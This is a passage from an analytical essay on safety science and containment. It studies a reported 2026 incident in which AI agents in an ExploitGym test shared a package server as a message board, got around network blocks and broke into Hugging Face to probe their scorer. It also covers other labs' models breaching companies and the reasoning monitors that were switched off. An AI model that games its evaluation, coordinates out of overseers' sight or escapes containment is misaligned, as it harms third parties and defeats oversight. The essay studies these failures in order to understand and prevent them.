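|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response were still unaware of the board's existence and the importance of the messages |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to agents in an ExploitGym run using the package server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
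| 5 July | The package server had failed, and responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it | Took the server offline, made repairs, and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | Asked Hugging Face the next day whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | An alert showed unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the tests and connected them to the intrusion |

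The agents had broken into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, so OpenAI took about a week to discover its part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI agrees that it should have responded earlier to some of them.

Structural secrecy explains this sequence best. People in one part of the company had seen the behaviour in May, and on-call staff had seen it in June, but the leaders responsible for the July response did not understand what was happening. The decision on 27 June is closer to normalization, since the responders knew that the agents were communicating in a way nobody had intended and let them continue. But normalization develops through repetition, and this was a single decision, which OpenAI's technical report does not connect to a deadline.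 False assurance may have contributed to the restart on 7 July, because OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, though agents had found new ones by the next day.

The investigation of the incident also shows how limited independent oversight still is. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and about 1,300 transcripts, and delegated much of the reading to AI tools that they called often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate and had the right to remove non-public information. Their remit did not include OpenAI's handling of the warnings. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It acknowledged that it had weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting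 investigators.

METR nevertheless thought the access set an excellent precedent. That does not fit well with Barkett and colleagues' idea that oversight has been eroding, as it did at Boeing. Oversight of AI developers seems to have been weak from the beginning, and outside researchers may now be gaining some access on terms the companies set. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that these investigations could take weeks or months.

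### What people left open and what the agents did

Several safeguards were missing before any agent did anything wrong. OpenAI had deliberately turned off some of them, because a test can't measure whether a model is able to attack software if a filter blocks the attempt.

| Safeguard | What people had done | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, standard instructions and automatic review of actions | OpenAI switched off the filters to measure full capability and did not apply the others | Did not have to get past them |
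| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | OpenAI used it on many training runs but not on these tests | Did not have to get past it |
| Separation of agents from one another | OpenAI gave many agents the same login to a package server that did not isolate its users | Turned the server into a message board, and built another after staff cleared the first |
| Separation from the internet | OpenAI blocked direct access, but the package server was able to reach the internet | Used previously unknown flaws to send requests through the server |
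| Hugging Face's own security | Some users had left login credentials exposed in public | Used the credentials, then found new flaws that took them further |

People outside OpenAI had also left systems open. The agents used a testing application on Modal, a cloud computing company, as a base for part of the attack. Modal's technology chief, quoted by Willison (2026), said a customer had set up the service so that anyone on the internet could run code on it.

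OpenAI has not explained why its reasoning monitors did not cover these tests. The computing power the monitors use is a possible reason, but there is no evidence that it was the actual one. OpenAI was certainly under production pressure in 2026, but none of the omissions in the table clearly involved removing a safeguard to increase output. This is therefore a weaker example of people bypassing safeguards than the factory guards or Uber's move to one operator.

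Similar incidents at other companies also combined human mistakes, such as weak or published passwords, with agents' own searching. KTVU's list includes three organizations that Anthropic's Claude broke into. Anthropic discovered the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Meta's Muse broke into another company after a misconfiguration gave it internet access during a test by Irregular, a security firm. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a cybersecurity test, in one case by guessing passwords and in the other two by finding passwords or other credentials in a public repository.

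### Would the missing safeguards have worked?

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That seems plausible, but the company had studied the incident by then and knew much better what to look for. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and staff who received one on 27 June let the run continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind any of its most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

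In ExploitGym tests after the incident, OpenAI also found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Their benefit during the incident would have depended on how common the behaviour was to begin with, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and one agent's success could help many others. The calculation used for repeated attacks on auto mode gives a rough idea of that benefit.

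If 20,000 agents act independently and each has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking out, the chance of at least one escape is about 86%. Reducing each agent's chance a hundredfold lowers that to about 2%. But if each agent's chance starts at one in 100, the same reduction still leaves about an 86% chance of at least one escape. The real agents were not independent because they shared what they learned, which would make a single escape more serious than the calculation suggests.

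A safer test would also have given the agents less reason to search. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR found that many agents had impossible tasks, and that ExploitGym's developers had not intended this. (Profile reported that some tasks were deliberately unsolvable, which METR's account contradicts.)

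The agents began looking for ways to cheat when the intended solution did not exist. Their situation was similar to that of the milling machine operator whose guard made the job impossible. In response, OpenAI is adding training that rewards a model for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. This resembles the interlock standard's advice to remove the incentive first.

### The agents did much of the searching

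About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and within hours they had found a way to produce the correct answer to any of the tasks without solving it. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answer. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

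By James's test, these agents had goals. When OpenAI cleared the message board, agents built another by a different method. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked a single agent that was trying to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way around them. With tens of thousands of agents running, some would have found openings by trying things at random, much as Rasmussen's workers drift into unsafe practice. But chance does not explain why one agent changed its method in response to the obstacle that had stopped it, or why hundreds of agents divided up the work of finding more openings.

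None of this depends on whether the agents have minds. OpenAI described the models as acting without malice, "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and a Hugging Face employee who helped write its report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Both statements could be true of agents that pass James's test. Some agents read the messages and declined to take part, and one warned the others that contacting a dataset's owner would cross a line.

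People left the gaps that the agents found, and they also helped cause the agents to search for them. OpenAI had chosen to train the model behind most of the attack to be persistent and to collaborate. During one of its training runs, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and OpenAI unintentionally rewarded some of that behaviour.

The premise that a contained system will not look for gaps is therefore false for the Hugging Face agents. After OpenAI left some safeguards off and gave the agents a server with hidden flaws, they needed nobody's help to work around the remaining barriers. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes OpenAI's decision to train its most advanced models with no internet access. This is a precaution against agents that look for gaps on their own.

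## Whether human workarounds can do the work of a goal

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did most of the searching themselves, so human workarounds explain only part of what happened there. Workarounds matter more for systems that don't search, such as reactors and milling machines. The argument is that people under pressure may do the searching for such a system, so that the people and the system together defeat containment as a goal-directed system would.

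That conclusion could mean that barriers fail as often as they would against an adversary, or that they fail in the same way. Simple arithmetic shows that barriers can fail together surprisingly often even when no one intends harm.

### Three barriers with a common cause

Suppose a plant has three barriers, any one of which would contain the hazard. Each is down in 1% of shifts, and the failures are independent, so one barrier's failure does not make another's more likely. The chance that all three are down in the same shift is

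0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

At a second plant the equipment never fails, but 1% of shifts are under heavy pressure to deliver. In those shifts, each barrier has a 50% chance of being out of action because somebody has disabled it. The chance that all three are down is now

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00125, or 1.25 in a thousand.

These figures are illustrative, but the second plant would have the better record for each barrier, with each down in only 0.5% of shifts. A manager who multiplied those averages would expect all three to be down together once in eight million shifts, when the true figure is once in 800. The manager's mistake is to treat the failures as independent when they have a common cause, a single condition that makes several failures more likely at once. Three people in different departments could each disable one barrier for their own reasons, without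 wanting all three down or even knowing that they are.

| Change at the second plant | Chance that every barrier is down in a shift |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 800 |
| Add a fourth barrier like the others | 1 in 1,600 |
| Halve the number of pressured shifts | 1 in 1,600 |
| Halve the chance that people disable each barrier in a pressured shift | 1 in 6,400 |

A fourth barrier would make a complete failure 100 times less likely at the first plant but only half as likely at the second, which would need 14 barriers to get the chance below one in a million. Giving people less reason to disable the barriers helps more, because the improvement applies to all three. The calculation may be too optimistic, since someone who has disabled one barrier may be more willing to disable the next. If people always disabled either all three or none, all three would be down once in 200 shifts.

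Bhopal may be a real example of a common cause. In December 1984, a pesticide plant released toxic gas over the Indian city. The plant was unprofitable and on its last production run before closing permanently, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology. The Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019) reports that the storage tank's refrigeration had been off for months. Chemical Processing's *Bhopal 40 Years Later* reports that other safety systems had decayed or been removed over the years, and that none was effective when the release began. Lack of money could explain all of this, but Chemical Processing also traces some of the problems to the original design.

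Automated checks can also fail from a common cause. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that a single unusual input can make AI agents with the same weakness all confidently give the same wrong answer, which a human supervisor may mistake for agreement. Three copies of one model checking each other's work may therefore give little more protection than one.

Extra barriers can also change how people behave. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, report that a new safeguard can make staff feel protected and encourage them to skip older precautions. The political scientist Scott Sagan raised a similar concern in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) about proposals to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the September 2001 attacks. He thought extra guards could reduce security through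 common-cause failures, through guards leaving the work to one another, and through managers taking more risks because they felt safer.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common causes. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn cites some evidence of all three effects at American nuclear plants, but he points out that Sagan's arguments don't rule out a substantial benefit from more guards. These arguments are a reason to check how people will respond to a new barrier before relying on it.

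### What an adversary would do differently

A flood can also knock out three barriers at once, though it has no goal. In seven out of eight pressured shifts at the imaginary plant, at least one barrier still works. An adversary who found two barriers down would try to disable the third, while a worker would leave it alone unless it was also slowing the job down.

Workers want to get their work done, not to release the hazard, so they remove the barriers that get in their way, while an adversary removes the ones that provide protection. A barrier that takes no extra time or effort is therefore fairly safe from workers, however important it is. Designers can make safeguards unobtrusive so that workers leave them in place, but that would do little to stop an adversary.

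People also usually stop when they see that they have caused harm. Uber suspended its road tests after Elaine Herzberg's death, and NASA grounded the shuttle after losing Challenger. An adversary might consider the same harm a success, or tolerate it in order to succeed.

Finally, people mostly search locally. As in Rasmussen's model, they try small variations on what they already do and keep the ones that save effort. That kind of search will usually miss a route that needs several steps, none of them useful alone. The Hugging Face agents could take such a route because they planned ahead and divided up the work. Still, many people searching locally can try a lot of variations. If 1,000 workers each try one a month, they will make 120,000 attempts in ten years, and their colleagues can copy whatever works.

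### When people don't stop

Stopping when people see harm offers little protection if the harm takes years to appear. Suppose a bypass injures someone once in every 1,000 shifts. If the injury is obvious, people can stop after the first one. If it takes ten years to show, a plant working 250 shifts a year will have run another 2,500 by then and caused two or three more injuries that nobody has noticed yet. Sedlar and colleagues describe normalization of deviance as a cycle that continues until something bad happens or someone from outside intervenes, and a harm that stays hidden would not break that cycle.

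People may also be slower to stop when the harm falls on others. Sedlar and colleagues note that medical staff mostly manage dangers to their patients, while workers in oil, gas or nuclear power are often in danger themselves. The factory surveys and hospital logs measure different things, so we can't compare them to learn whether hospital staff bypass safeguards more often for this reason. Self-interest is not a very strong protection, since machine operators disable guards that protect their own hands. People who are safe themselves can also still care about those at risk, and clinicians often say they departed from procedure to spare the patient discomfort.

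Competition may be the most important exception, because the activity can continue even if one person or company stops. If ten companies decide independently and each has a 90% chance of keeping a costly safeguard, the chance that all ten keep it is about 35%. If one company drops the safeguard and gains customers, the others have a reason to follow. This can happen without any company searching for anything, because customers reward whichever one happens to drop the safeguard first.

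### Critch's agent-agnostic processes

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) describes processes that tend to continue regardless of who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can lead along the way without changing where the group ends up.

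Critch's main example is a story in which AI software gradually takes over running companies. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind. The automated ones increasingly trade with each other and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. In one version of the story, software replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. In a third, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with strict rules have to relax them or fall behind. Critch attributes the same ending in every version to competitive pressure, which he describes as a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course as a thermostat does.

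If such processes exist, they would provide much of the support that the claim about workarounds needs. If someone stopped one company, another would take over its part, and the process would reach the same result by another route. The market as a whole would then pass a version of James's test even if no single company did. But Critch advises against treating these processes as agents, because he thinks the confusion would outweigh the benefit.

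The restaurant example makes the idea look simpler than it is. The walkers keep going because they all want to reach the restaurant, but the companies in the story have no shared goal of excluding people. Several versions of a story can illustrate how a process might persist, but they are not evidence that a real one would, because the same author chose all the endings.

Readers of the post raised two relevant objections. One was that Critch had not explained why a company whose software was faithful to its owners would put production ahead of their interests. The other was that competition already makes people produce a great deal, mostly things that other people want, and that protecting human interests would cost a competitive company very little.

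In reply, Critch imagined a board that meets regularly with its automated chief executive to check that the software is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down compared with its rivals, so the board tells the software to go ahead without the meetings. Every board would prefer that they all kept meeting, but they fail to agree on it.

The example answers the first objection fairly well, because the software follows the board's instructions and the board removes the safeguard for speed. Uber's move from two operators to one was a similar decision. The example is a weaker answer to the second objection. A company could probably keep holding meetings that reduced its output by a thousandth, but perhaps not ones that reduced it by a third, and Critch doesn't say which is more realistic. He accepts that some of these processes are beneficial, and cites research on industries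 where competition has raised safety standards.

### Does "force" name a cause?

"Production pressure" and "market forces" could just be short names for many separate decisions. If so, saying that pressure caused those decisions would add nothing. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to Critch's idea and posts as tkgilbert, disagrees. He argues that people's roles and the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies, regulation or unions, can explain an outcome better than the choices of particular firms.

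We could test whether pressure is a cause by changing one thing at a time. If it is, replacing the people should leave the result much the same, and reducing the pressure on the same people should change it. A quantity that summarizes many small events can still pass such a test. For example, the temperature of a gas summarizes the motion of its molecules, and raising it in a sealed container makes the gas push harder on the walls.

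Writers on accidents often infer production pressure from the behaviour they want to explain, rather than measuring it independently, as we measure temperature with a thermometer. If a safeguard disappears, they conclude that the pressure was high, and if it survives, that the pressure was bearable. Because this explanation fits either result, it can't tell us why the safeguard disappeared or survived. A better test would measure pressure beforehand, using indicators such as staffing levels or the number of days left before a deadline.

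The cases don't give a consistent answer. There is good evidence that the wish for output influenced Uber's move to one operator per car, but at the software company that set out to double its output, new tools seem to have mattered more than the target.

People under the same pressure also make different choices. Thiokol's engineers and managers faced the same launch date and customer but disagreed about launching. Pressure may have made approval more likely without making it inevitable. Calling it a "force" would not excuse the managers from responsibility for their decision.

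### Cases chosen because they ended badly

A collection of disasters can show that drift sometimes ends in disaster, but not how often. Suppose researchers find ten organizations that had disasters after years of accepted departures from the rules. That would be half of all the organizations that drifted this way if there were 20 of them, but only one in 2,000 if there were 20,000. The ten accident reports would read the same either way. Sedlar and colleagues cite an article on the oil and gas industry that says shortcuts rarely lead to serious safety problems and often help a company meet its targets, which suggests that the true rate may be low.

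Barkett and colleagues say the same review found consistent evidence of normalization in every sector it examined, which overstates the evidence. Sedlar and colleagues found their papers by searching databases for "normalization of deviance" and similar phrases, then excluded those that did not discuss the idea. A sector could therefore be in the review only if someone had already applied the concept to it. Of the 33 papers that remained, 21 relied on secondary data and seven others were case studies. One person coded the material, and the team describes its model as preliminary and untested. The review is a good guide to how researchers use the concept, but it can't be used to estimate how common normalization is.

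The factory surveys and hospital logs are better for that purpose. Sedlar and colleagues also describe a study in which the number of anomalies reported on shuttle missions fell over time before both the Challenger and the Columbia disasters. The researchers thought staff had got used to the anomalies rather than fixing them, though successful repairs would also reduce the number of reports. The study followed a trend across many missions, which helps, but people study the shuttle programme largely because of its two disasters.

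One clear case would be enough to show that people can defeat several barriers without meaning to cause harm, so this narrow claim doesn't need a rate. But the lack of a rate matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing workarounds.

### How hindsight changes the picture

After an accident, investigators know which of the many departures from procedure mattered, so they can trace the accident back to them and call the pattern drift. To the people involved, the same departures may have looked like sensible adjustments, and usually they were. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the full evidence for normalization exists only after the failure it is supposed to predict.

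Definitions can make the problem worse. In Sedlar and colleagues' model, normalization begins when people first make a habit of departing from the original procedure. A team that improves a bad procedure and a team that abandons a good one would both meet that definition as soon as the change became a habit. Improvements like the first team's are not unusual, since nurses' workarounds can make patients safer. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, reports a similar criticism, that people who call accidents "normal" or "abnormal" don't account enough for the variation a system can allow.

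A fairer test would hide the outcome from the people judging. Researchers could give experienced investigators the records of organizations that later had accidents, mixed with records of similar ones that did not, and ask which departures looked dangerous. If the investigators did no better than chance, "normalization of deviance" would be little more than a label people apply after an accident. The reviews of overridden drug alerts come closer to this test because they judged the overrides themselves instead of working back from an accident.

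Warnings made before an accident are also less open to the objection. Boisjoly warned about the field joints six months before the Challenger launch, so his warning did not depend on hindsight. But people remember it partly because it came true. It would be stronger evidence if we knew how many equally serious warnings had come before safe flights.

### Organizations that rarely fail

Some organizations seem to work under constant pressure without drifting into disaster. Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began studying them at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s, according to Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, and Karl Weick soon joined the group. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, and called such places high-reliability organizations. If they are right, a well-run organization can get people under pressure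 to look for small faults and report them instead of looking for shortcuts, so that their searching strengthens the barriers.

Sagan became the best-known critic of this research with his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In a passage quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), he described the researchers' view as the "much more plausible" one that a properly designed organization can compensate for well-known human weaknesses, and he did not accuse them of being naive about human nature.

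Sagan tested that view on the American military's control of nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces his conclusion. The United States demanded that its nuclear forces always be able to strike, even after a devastating attack, and that they never have a serious accident or allow unauthorized use. Few organizations could have had a stronger reason to be careful, yet Sagan found a series of dangerous incidents, some of them during the Cuban missile crisis. He blamed "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than incompetence, and he thought the military had done better than anyone should reasonably have expected.

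Both sides can cite a near miss as evidence. A defender of high-reliability theory can say that the safeguards worked, while Sagan thought that individuals' good sense and luck had prevented some of the worst outcomes. To decide between them, one would have to determine whether each incident was stopped by a barrier the organization had built or by something it could not have counted on.

The high-reliability research also has a selection problem, because the researchers chose organizations for their good records, and some organizations will have good records by chance. If 100 organizations each had a 5% chance of a major accident every year, about 36 of them would get through 20 years without one. Someone who studied only those 36 would probably find shared habits and might wrongly conclude that the habits had kept them safe.

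*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the findings on high-reliability organizations are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. One reason for caution is that reliability and safety differ. The Therac-25's software reliably carried out its instructions, including the faulty ones. Another is that an aircraft carrier's crew performs similar operations thousands of times and knows most of the ways they can go wrong. Critch wants AI safety researchers to learn from high-reliability organizations, but the developers of a new AI model don't have that experience with it.

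Haavik says that the main arguments in these debates have hardly changed, and that critics still complain about vague definitions. More case studies of famous failures and successes are unlikely to settle the debates. Researchers would learn more by choosing organizations without looking at their accident records, measuring how staff treat safeguards, and then waiting to see which organizations have accidents.
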